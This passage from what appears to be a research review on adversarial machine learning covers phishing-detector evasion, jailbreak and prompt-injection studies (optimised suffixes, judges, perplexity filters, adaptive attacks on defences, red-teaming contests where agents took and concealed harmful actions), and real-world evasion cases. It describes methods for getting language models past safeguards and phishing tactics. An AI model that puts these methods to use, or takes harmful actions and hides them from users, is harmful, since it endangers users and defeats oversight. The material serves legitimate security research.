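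The cost of changing a feature reflects how long the change takes to have an effect. Surface features, such as the links on a page or its security certificate, have a cost of one unit per step. The cost is three per step for a domain's registration period and four for its age or traffic. The paper cites evidence that half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours, so changes that take weeks are usually too slow to be useful.

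Let C(x → x′) be the total cost of turning features x into x′, and f the classifier. The minimal evasion cost is

MEC(x) = min C(x → x′), over all x′ with f(x′) = "legitimate"

This is the smallest-change problem again, except that the quantity to minimise is a price instead of a norm. The options are few enough that a program can usually find the exact minimum in under a second.

The researchers tested four kinds of classifier on 300 phishing sites that all four had caught. For every classifier, the median change needed to evade detection was 2, equivalent to moving one surface feature from −1 to +1. Three features accounted for 82 to 96 per cent of the changes. Choosing a more sophisticated classifier raised accuracy on unaltered sites from 92.7 to 96.5 per cent but did not increase the median change needed for evasion.

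Allagan and colleagues explain this with a cost floor. If a share α of the detected sites can get through with one change at the lowest price, c_min, then

Pr(MEC ≤ c_min) ≥ α

This follows from the definition of MEC. It does not prove that every classifier is equally weak, because α depends on the classifier, and one that ignored the features that are easy to change could have a lower α. The evidence for a shared weakness is the measurement that about 31 per cent of sites needed only one unit.

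Removing cheap features helps only if the developer removes all of the important ones. The researchers tested eight features that relied mostly on expensive signals but still included the security certificate, which a phisher can get free within a day. The median cost stayed at 2. When they also assumed that phishers could not make the expensive signals look fully legitimate, 17 to 19 per cent of sites could not evade the more complex classifiers, but the median cost for the rest was still 2.

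The prices are the researchers' own estimates, and nobody built any of the altered sites. The calculation changes one feature at a time and ignores side effects. It also finds the cheapest way to evade the classifier, which a phisher who cannot test the classifier may miss. The result is therefore best read as a low estimate of what this kind of change would cost an attacker. It gives developers a practical reason to check which features are cheap to fake before looking for a better algorithm.

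### Deceiving the visitor as well

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to deceive a person. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the changes that fool a detector also make visitors suspicious.

They trained a random forest that caught 98 per cent of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways: adding a row of small images at the foot of the page, putting typing errors in the text, making the password box show the password, and using a new background image. They kept the versions that evaded the random forest. They also used 28 pages that had evaded a commercial detector in live use.

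Each of the 470 participants judged screenshots of 15 pages that either belonged to well-known brands or imitated them. Half of the participants saw legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw legitimate pages, four of the laboratory pages and four of the pages from live use.

Three of the four laboratory changes deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. The exception was typing errors, which participants noticed significantly more often. People tended to overlook a new background, although it alters far more pixels than a few misspelt words. A limit on pixel changes would therefore have ruled out the background change and allowed the typing errors.

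Even a change that people notice can be worthwhile, because the phisher needs to succeed twice:

chance of deceiving a target = chance of passing the detector × chance of deceiving a visitor

If an ordinary phishing page passes 2 per cent of the time, as in this experiment, and deceives 40 per cent of the people who see it, it deceives 0.8 per cent of its targets. If typing errors raised the chance of passing to 60 per cent but lowered the chance of deceiving a visitor to 25 per cent, the page would deceive 15 per cent of its targets.

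Participants also spotted the pages from live use more often than ordinary phishing pages. Criminals may have accepted this in order to get past the detector, or they may have made worse pages. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the two groups of pages were not versions of the same originals.

People who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising phishing pages that imitated it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the reason. All the participants knew they were looking for phishing, and a distracted person who isn't looking for it is probably easier to deceive. The study is therefore better evidence about which changes people notice than about how many people a page would deceive.

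## Experiments and contests with language models

A language model reads a text and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers train chatbots built on these models to refuse some requests. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a reply that the developer has prohibited. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in an email or web page that the user's AI agent will read.

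### No original, no distance, no label

Image attacks need a limit on how much the image can change because the right answer depends on the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that jailbreaks have no such dependence. If a model should never give instructions for a certain weapon, that holds for every input, so S(x) can contain every possible text. Some of these attacks are still pointless, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied.

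Prompt injection keeps a relation but has no distance. Let c be everything the agent reads, including one email that the attacker writes. The perturbation set is

S(c) = { c with any text u in place of the email }

The attacker cannot change the rest of c, but can write anything in u.

Chatbot prompts also have no single right answer, so researchers cannot maximise the loss on a true label. They search for an attack using a substitute for that loss, and a judge then decides whether the attack succeeded.

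### The optimised suffix

The best-known substitute objective comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a request that the model would refuse. A program searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Each part of this attack has a counterpart in a targeted attack on an image.

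| Part of the definition | Image classifier | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point x | a photograph | a request |
| Altered input x′ | the photograph with small changes | the request followed by a suffix s |
| Perturbation set S(x) | a norm ball | x followed by any l tokens |
| Target t | a wrong label | the opening words of a reply that agrees |
| Loss L | −ln of the probability of t | −ln of the probability of t |
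| Success | the model gives the label t | a judge decides |

Write x ⊕ s for the request followed by the suffix, and V for the set of all tokens. The attacker's problem is to find

s_adv = arg min L(θ, x ⊕ s, t), with s ranging over all strings of l tokens from V

The target t has several tokens, t₁ to t_H, and the model computes a probability for each one given everything before it. The loss is therefore a sum:

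L(θ, x′, t) = −ln p(t₁ | x′) − ln p(t₂ | x′, t₁) − … − ln p(t_H | x′, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

The relation restricts where the attacker may write and how much, but not how strange the result looks. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, S(x) has about 10⁹⁰ members. The gradient can only indicate which tokens to try, so the search takes many attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the usual search as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix.

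A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. The attack relies on the model carrying on once it has begun to agree. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found an exception in Gemma-7b, a small open model. Attacks soon made the target words highly probable, but the model often refused immediately after writing them.

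### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Early papers measured an attack's success by checking the model's reply for stock phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the expressions on a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule counts meaningless text as a success, and it counts a complete set of harmful instructions as a failure if the reply mentions that they are illegal.

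Researchers now usually ask another language model. The judge J reads the reply and the original request and returns 1 if the reply is a harmful answer to that request. If M(x′) is the reply to the altered input, the attack succeeds when

J(M(x′), x) = 1

The original request x has to appear in this condition, or an attacker could succeed by asking about something else.

To test the judges, two of Boreiko's team labelled 2,000 replies by hand.

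| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| JailbreakBench's judge | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 77% | 52% | 8% |

If an attack really succeeds on 80 per cent of requests and these error rates hold, its measured success rate would be 66 per cent with HarmBench's judge, 47 per cent with JailbreakBench's and 40 per cent with Llama Guard. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for the same attack because they used different judges. Boreiko and colleagues note that a perfect judge would solve jailbreaks, since a developer could use it to block every harmful reply. Tramèr and colleagues made the same point about a perfect measure of distance between images.

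A judge's scores can also be biased towards a particular defence. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence whose filter resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because the judge would miss the same harmful replies that the filter fails to block.

An attack's success is easier to judge when the attacker wants an agent to do something specific, such as send an email to a certain address, because an ordinary program can check whether the agent did it.

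### Limits on the text and on computing

Boreiko and colleagues wanted a limit that would do for text what the norm ball does for images, so that researchers could compare attacks under the same rules. They chose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. From a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and forum posts, they counted how often each token follows each other token. These counts give P(w₂ | w₁), the estimated probability that w₂ comes next after w₁. For a run of eight tokens, the perplexity is

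PPL = ( 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) )^(1/7)

If each token had a probability of one in 100 given the one before, the perplexity would be 100. The researchers set the limit at 38,276, which 99.9 per cent of ordinary text satisfies. The attacker's perturbation set becomes

S = { x′ : every run of eight tokens in x′ has a perplexity below 38,276 }

This definition restricts the kind of text the attacker may send. It has no starting point, so the text doesn't have to resemble any other text.

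Researchers tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped almost every attack by the two strongest methods in their original form. A developer who tested only those versions would have concluded that the filter worked. The researchers then adapted all five attacks to stay within the filter's limit. One of them, a random search, tries substitutions and keeps those that raise the probability of the target words. Its average success rate was 89 per cent without the limit and 82 per cent with it. For the gradient-based suffix attack, the rates were 28 and 24 per cent. Three attacks designed to produce fluent text had success rates of 10 to 22 per cent without the limit, and the limit hardly affected them.

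A stricter limit blocks more attacks but also rejects more ordinary text, much as robust image models lose accuracy on ordinary images. When the researchers set the limit so that 5 per cent of ordinary text would fail, the random search struggled to exceed a 25 per cent success rate on one model, compared with about 62 per cent under the looser limit.

The perplexity limit assumes that a filter screens the model's input, or that attackers write like the people in the sample. Few attackers have a reason to write that way unless a filter forces them to. The sample was also officially English only. When the researchers translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 69 per cent of the Finnish versions, 29 per cent of the German and none of the Chinese. A company with Finnish customers could not use the filter unchanged, and an attacker who writes plain Finnish would fall outside the threat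 model.

The researchers also report the number of arithmetic operations each attack needs. This count does not depend on the attacker's hardware, but using it assumes that computing is the main resource an attacker spends. Someone who writes a jailbreak by hand uses almost no computing, but may spend a week on it and lose several accounts.

The choice of perplexity filter can change how much computation an attack needs. Some filters compute perplexity with the target model instead of with word counts. On one model, the random search succeeded equally often against both kinds of filter, but the median attack needed 4.5 times as many operations when the filter used the model. Boreiko and colleagues call the apparent gain a false sense of security. On a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, the median attack would take about 39 minutes instead of about 9, which would deter few attackers.

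### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the largest re-test of defences for language models. They complain that developers had gone back to testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks, years after the re-tests on image models had shown why that fails. They attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the papers proposing the defences had reported success rates near zero.

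All of their attackers repeatedly propose inputs, score the results, and use the best candidates to propose more. They differ in how they propose inputs.

- A gradient attacker uses the target's gradient to choose which tokens to replace.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes attacks and receives a score for each, and whose parameters change to make high-scoring attacks more likely.
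- A search attacker asks a language model to improve on the best attempts so far, without changing that model's parameters.
- Human attackers write inputs themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The search attacker tried to inject instructions into an agent in 80 scenarios. The table compares it with a standard attack that uses the same wording every time.

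| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, while PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent twice with different tasks and checks whether the same suspicious action appears. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who relied on it could have given any defence a perfect score. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

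The paper says that defences such as Spotlighting add no robustness. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, but Spotlighting cut the search attacker's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the search ran once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The researchers expect that more attempts would also break GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

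The team left out one kind of defence, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, so that text planted in an email cannot add a new action. Attacks on such an agent would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This design suits only some tasks, but it protects the system without requiring the model to recognise an attack. Critics of the definition say research neglects this kind of protection.

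### Are gradients unnecessary?

Hundreds of contestants together did better than a single run of the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent with up to 800 queries. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

These results suggest that attackers of language models can succeed without the target's gradient. Boreiko and colleagues' random search also supports this, since it was about three times as successful as the gradient attack. With images, however, simple gradient methods had outperformed people, so how much a gradient helps seems to depend on the kind of input.

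Gradients may still be useful for attacks on text. Nasr and colleagues considered them unreliable for text and used the gradient attacker against only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for reinforcement learning. Their study therefore has almost no direct comparison between gradient attacks and other methods. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed gradient methods that did much better than older ones, so the weak results of 2024 may be due as much to poor algorithms as to any limit on the approach.

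Attackers without the target's gradient may still need information that many commercial services hide. The random search and the reinforcement-learning attacker both used the target's probabilities for certain words, and the search attacker received the filters' confidence scores. The reinforcement-learning attacker also computes gradients, but of its own model, not the target.

The loop of proposing, scoring and selecting searches for the worst input in a set, as in the definition, but automated scores can mislead it. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Human contestants follow a similar loop, but they can recognise a promising near miss without a formula for the loss.

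### Public contests

The contests also show how much a success rate depends on who is attacking. In one of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, contestants succeeded with 9.3 per cent of their submissions against an undefended model and 23.8 per cent against the same model behind a filter. The filter probably did not help the contestants. Different people may have attempted each version, and people who find a working method tend to reuse it.

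*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a larger contest, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts made a model break its rules, and contestants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Instructions planted in outside data succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct requests in a chat.

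Gray Swan, the company that hosted that contest, ran another in late 2025 with AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The 464 contestants had to make an agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack.

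Contestants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success also required the model to hide the harmful action, which lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts but hid it in only about half of those.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-message attacks, because contestants knew more than a real attacker would. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing and knew the exact action they had to cause. But the average success rate over all attempts includes beginners' attempts and rough drafts, so it can understate the danger from a skilled attacker who keeps trying. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is closer to a worst case,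 at 13 out of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Both the rules and the models changed between the two contests, so the 13 out of 37 may not show progress since the spring, when every model failed on every behaviour. The spring contest had about 1,900 attempts for each pair of model and scenario, compared with about 600 in the later one, and it did not require concealment.

A few people strongly influenced the results. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, whereas none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against one of the weaker models worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore gain from practising on a strong model, as image attackers do on a substitute model, without needing a gradient.

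These models are now about a year old. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The report also describes a public contest with large prizes for attacking agents in the form companies deploy. In all the earlier contests, the organisers supplied the target and the goal, and nobody risked arrest or had to earn a living from the result.

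### Is the simpler problem better science?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has made adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attacker of an image classifier can change only the input, but in some recent work on language models the attacker may also retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial. Without a bounded set of perturbations, developers cannot certify that a model is robust, and without a good automatic attack they cannot train against the worst case. Many leading models are also available only through services that companies update without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

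Like Goodfellow, they partly defend the norm ball as a problem on which researchers could measure progress, although it remains unsolved after a decade. They recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they are demonstrating a real danger or studying a well-defined problem, and that reviewers judge the paper accordingly.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field has finally moved from a toy problem to the real one, which was always this difficult. Another is that jailbreaks are simpler than image attacks because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They answer that a user can split a harmful question into harmless ones, so it is hard to say which outputs the model should avoid.

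Another reply is that several imperfect layers of protection may be enough in practice. Critics of this argument agree that layers have protected users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test complex and secret systems. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but doubt that the worst case has improved much.

Their complaint about evaluation applies more strongly to jailbreaks than to prompt injection, because a prompt injection contest can define success as a particular action by an agent and check it with a program. Researchers can also state a bounded problem for text, as Boreiko and colleagues did with a perplexity limit, but few real attackers would have to obey that limit.

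### A verdict that depends on the attacker's budget

Research on model theft shows the consequences of leaving the attacker's limits unstated. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". One defence, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of words so that the student learns less from them. Its original test suggested that the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy moderately and the student's much more.

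Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, repeated the test with different attackers. They describe a threat model by the number of queries the attacker can make (Q), the number of different questions the attacker has (D), and the features of the service the attacker can use (P). The original test set Q equal to D, at 5,231 mathematics problems, and trained the student on the answers exactly as received.

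| Assumed attacker | Result of the defence |
|---|---|
| asks each question once and uses the answers unedited | the student loses much of its accuracy |
| asks each question once and tidies the answers | the student recovers much of the loss |
| has at least twice as many queries as questions | almost no effect at the three weakest of five settings |
| has extra queries and some control over how replies begin | almost no effect at any of the five settings |

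Tidying the answers needs no more access than the original test allowed, so that test overstated the protection even against attackers with only that access. The other changes concern the attacker's resources and the features the company offers. Some companies let customers write the beginning of a reply, while others have removed the option, so the same defence could be useful at one company and nearly useless at another.

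Libon and colleagues suggest setting Q, the number of queries a test allows the attacker, to at least the number an honest customer would need. Because the defence makes some of the teacher's answers wrong, that customer would have to ask some questions more than once. The company can estimate how many queries the customer would need from the defence's error rate.

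## Deployed systems and incident records

Evidence about real attackers comes from companies that search their own logs, researchers who collect what attackers leave online, and databases of published incidents. Nobody chooses the target, decides what the attacker can see and records the result, as someone does in a contest or experiment. All three sources can miss the kind of attack that the formal definition describes.

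### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam. In their example, an attacker wants to post a pornographic picture with a link that users may click. Research papers usually assume this attacker faces a single classifier, which immediately blocks or accepts the picture. At Facebook, that classifier is part of the last of four layers, and the post has to get through all of them.

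| Layer | What it checks | What it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | whether a program is performing the action | scripts, bots and emulators, including those that send many test queries in a short time |
| Access | whether the user obtained the right to post legitimately | fake accounts, hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's | spam, fake engagement, bulk copying of data |
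| Application | what the post contains | nudity, hate speech, terrorist material |

The automation layer also covers visitors who have not logged in. The activity layer uses signals such as how an account interacts with other users, which actions it performs and how fast. Spammers have to differ from ordinary users in some of these ways to achieve their aims.

Any layer may combine neural networks, simpler learned models and hand-written rules. The first three layers mostly apply standard security practice, and some of their checks may need no machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the application layer, which has to assess the content itself. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues add that few events reach this layer. If the earlier layers work well, most remaining violations are small-scale and come from real users.

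The paper gives no figures for how much each layer stops. If each independently stopped half of all spam posts, about 6 per cent would get through. But someone posting by hand at a normal pace from a hijacked account might pass the first three layers nearly every time. The content classifier would then be the only real obstacle, as it is in research papers.

### Attacks that need an answer

Attackers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them. The layers also share information. For example, if a check for fake accounts flags an account as suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, the system may lower the number of actions the account can take. A separate component then chooses how to respond to a malicious post, and may ban the user, remove the post, show a test for bots or wait. Two identical posts can get different responses for reasons outside the attacker's control.

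This is a serious problem for an attack that works by comparing answers. Suppose an attacker uses a ten-answer binary search to find the least blur that gets a picture accepted. If one answer in five is wrong because of something other than the picture, such as the account's history, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The attacker could post each picture nine times and use the majority answer. If the errors are independent, that raises the chance to about 82 per cent, but it takes 90 posts, and the automation and activity layers exist to catch bursts of similar posts.

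Slow answers also make an attack harder to carry out. The original RayS attack on a commercial detector of adult images used 225 queries. If each query depended on the previous answer, and each answer took a day to arrive, the attack would last more than seven months.

Delayed feedback, like query monitoring, gives much less protection against an attacker who prepares the picture on a substitute model. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that complexity does not make a system secure either, and then discuss a commercial detector that simple tricks could confuse.

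### A month of phishing pages

A large security company uses the detector to find phishing pages. The detector combines several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare a page's appearance with that of known sites and find the boxes where visitors type. The company automatically blocks or allows pages based on their combined score, and sends pages with an uncertain score to human analysts. To find out whether a page has evaded detection, a phisher has to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether the company blocklists it.

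Apruzzese and colleagues searched the detector's logs for July 2022, limited to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month, and its results were uncertain for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots.

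The other 4,500 or so looked unlike anything in the training data. Some showed a new logo, for instance, and others had the changing backgrounds typical of Netflix pages. New material therefore caused far more uncertainty than possible attacks did. About 2 per cent of the examined screenshots were possible attacks, or roughly 200 for the whole month if the unexamined half was similar.

The researchers then studied the 100 candidates in detail and counted the tactics.

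| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| changing how the company's name looks | 25 |
| blurring the logo | 23 |
| cropping | 20 |
| leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| leaving out the logo | 13 |
| using a different logo | 12 |
| stretching the logo | 11 |
| duplicating forms or images | 10 |
| putting patterns in the background, often behind the logo | 8 |
| disguising login words, for example as "Passwrd" | 6 |
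| masking part of the image | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read the company's name from the image, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Anyone with an image editor can use them without knowing the detector's parameters.

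Some of these pages may not be attacks on the detector. A blurred logo could be a poor copy, and a phisher may leave out a logo to save time. The researchers inferred the purpose of each change from its appearance, so the number of deliberate evasions may be below 100.

### The pages nobody examined

The sample includes only pages with uncertain scores, so it omits the most successful attacks, which the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

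This matters especially for the question of gradients. An attacker who maximises the loss, as in the formal definition, pushes a page as far as possible towards being confidently classified as legitimate. If the attack succeeded, the page would not be in the sample. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that works stops just past the point where the classification flips, so the page would probably be in the sample. The sample is therefore better evidence against smallest-change attacks than against the stronger, loss-maximising attacks that Biggio and Roli expect from a sensible attacker.

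Inspection by eye is also a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible, although the researchers might have noticed an ordinary-looking page with an uncertain score. Even if they could recognise every computed attack, finding none among 100 randomly chosen candidates would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such attacks made up no more than 3 per cent of all candidates.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that they cannot rule out gradient-based attacks with certainty because a computed change is extremely hard to distinguish from an educated guess, and the only sure way to know would be to ask the attacker. On one slide, they repeat the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their paper's title is much firmer. They still think it sensible to conclude that attackers would choose methods that work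 with few resources over those that need many, but they infer this from the resources required and did not observe it.

Screenshots of all 100 pages are on the researchers' website, so others can check the classification. Checking for the missing attacks would require different data. A company could examine a random sample of the pages its detector passed, or start with passed pages that customers later reported as phishing.

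### Altered pictures on Chinese platforms

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied advertisers who put contact details on pornographic pictures and post them on platforms that ban such material. (Kan Yuan is not the Yuan who led the 2024 study of phishing pages.) The advertised products include gambling sites, illegal pharmacies and sex apps. The study began with pictures that attackers had posted and did not depend on one detector's uncertain scores.

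The researchers downloaded about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Their program kept images that contained text or a QR code, since advertisements need to include contact details. It then located each person in an image and checked that region separately for pornographic content, so that noise elsewhere in the image had less effect. Finally, it ran the flagged images through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that evaded at least one.

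This produced more than 4,000 confirmed pictures, or about one in every 1,000 images. The advertisers had added noise or textures, blurred parts of the picture or applied colour filters. Some had converted the picture to greyscale, which removes the skin colours that many detectors use. One picture had transparent areas, so it showed different content on a white background than on a black one.

Some advertisers also altered the QR codes, replacing the square markers in the corners with less conspicuous round ones. Three common scanning programs could not find the round markers, but the scanner in WeChat, a popular Chinese messaging app, could. The altered codes had to be unreadable to some programs while still working in others.

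Of the pictures that evaded at least one of the four detectors, 35.6 per cent evaded all four. The researchers left out the pictures that every detector caught. If, for example, advertisers had posted 6,000 altered pictures and all four detectors had caught the same 2,000, about 24 per cent of the 6,000 would have evaded every detector.

These advertisers are a partial counterexample to the claim that real attackers do not behave as the definition describes. They alter images to fool image classifiers, and they work under a constraint of sorts, because customers must still find the picture attractive and be able to read the contact details. But this constraint does not require the changes to be small. In their conference slides, Yuan and colleagues contrast these pictures with the usual adversarial examples, whose noise is nearly invisible, and with corrupted images, whose noise makes them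 meaningless.

The paper describes the real images as "less optimal yet equally effective", and says that nobody had yet found evidence of attackers using nearly invisible changes. The researchers examined Yahoo's detector, whose model is public, to learn why the visible changes worked. Its first layer picks out edges, and the changes made the edges much less clear, though an advertiser could discover that blurring helps without knowing this.

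The study's sample is better than the phishing sample in one respect, because it includes pictures that a commercial detector confidently passed. It could have included a picture that an advertiser had invisibly changed to fool one of the four detectors, provided the researchers' own program still flagged it. It would have missed changes that also fooled that program, and any picture that the platforms had removed before the download.

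Advertisers also needed accounts to post from. The researchers traced the pictures to 3,080 accounts on Tieba and 472 on Weibo, of which 1,676 (47 per cent) had been hijacked from ordinary users. A defence like Facebook's access layer might therefore stop many of these posts without examining the pictures. One campaign used 1,325 pictures to promote more than seven apps. Some advertisers seem to have taken other advertisers' pictures and replaced the contact details, so even a promoter with no skill at altering pictures could use ones that already worked.

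### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of AI failures. In August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports, Apruzzese and colleagues got two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". According to their slides, they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations.

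A search for two technical terms can easily miss relevant incidents, because a journalist describing a phishing page with a blurred logo would probably use neither term. The researchers also note that they could search only reported incidents.

An attack gets into an incident database only if the victim notices it, works out how it was done and lets someone publish the details. Suppose criminals carried out 1,000 gradient-based attacks in a year, and victims noticed 10 per cent of them, identified the method in 5 per cent of those and allowed publication of 20 per cent of those identified. The database would gain one entry. Security researchers who break a product usually want to publish the result, so the databases probably overrepresent attacks by researchers relative to those by criminals.

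Two reviews of recorded cases are consistent with this. Both drew on ATLAS, where the American research organisation MITRE publicly catalogues attacks on AI systems. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, most of them from ATLAS and the rest from well-known papers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* discusses four. Three cases appear in both reviews, so together they cover nine different cases.

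| Case | Who was responsible | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | outside security researchers | added harmless text to malware |
| Proofpoint spam filter | outside security researchers | trained a copy of the filter and attacked the copy |
| Kaspersky malware detector | the company's own researchers | trained a copy of the detector and attacked the copy |
| Clearview AI face recognition | outside security researchers | found code and passwords on a badly configured server |
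| Hat against face recognition | academic researchers | printed a computed pattern and wore it |
| Speaker verification | academic researchers | played a computed sound while someone spoke |
| Translation service | academic researchers | trained a copy from the service's answers |
| Bing search | Microsoft, according to Google | copied Google's search results, which Microsoft denied |
| Chinese tax system | criminals | animated photographs of other people |

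Only the tax fraud involves criminals who fooled a model. Raff and colleagues say that a real-world case should involve a target outside academia and an attacker who means harm, and that many cases described as "real-world" do not meet these conditions.

However, the list cannot show how often real attackers use algorithms, because Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone. In one excluded case, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a review of algorithmic attacks, but it removes much of the evidence that attackers work by hand.

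The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases are the closest to the formal definition. Proofpoint, an email security company, put its filter's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, trained a copy of the filter on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that evaded the original. Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because, according to the company's response, the attack did not affect other parts of the detection system. In Kaspersky's system, a customer's computer extracts features from a suspicious file and uploads only those features. The service replies with a verdict, and researchers used these verdicts to train a copy of the model.

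These two cases show that skilled people can attack commercial products through a substitute model, but not that criminals have done so. Eykholt and colleagues observe that in all four of their cases the attacker either could query the model without limit or had access to the model itself. They found no discussion of monitoring or logging as a defence in the cases that involved queries.

### The Cylance bypass

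Cylance sold an antivirus program that used machine learning to recognise malware. To reduce false alarms, the program had a list of features typical of certain trusted files. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber published a way to evade detection, which Raff and colleagues describe. An attacker could work out the list by reverse-engineering the program, then insert strings from the list into a malicious file. The program then classified the file as harmless.

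In this account, the attacker copied text from a list and added it to a file, with no limit on how much, and used no gradient or search for the worst input. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the "good word" attack that Lowd and Meek had described 14 years earlier. The attacker did not have to guess the good words in this case, because they were inside the program.

In this case, the usual research assumption that the attacker knows the model's internals was realistic, because antivirus companies sell their products to home users, who can examine them for as long as they like. But an attacker with that knowledge found a shortcut that made optimisation unnecessary, which undermines the usual assumption that attackers optimise.

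The two researchers disclosed the weakness to help fix it, and Raff and colleagues say criminals may never have used it. Raff and colleagues still consider this one of the few cases where the solution had to include a more robust model, and they report that Cylance's response included one.

### Face-verification fraud

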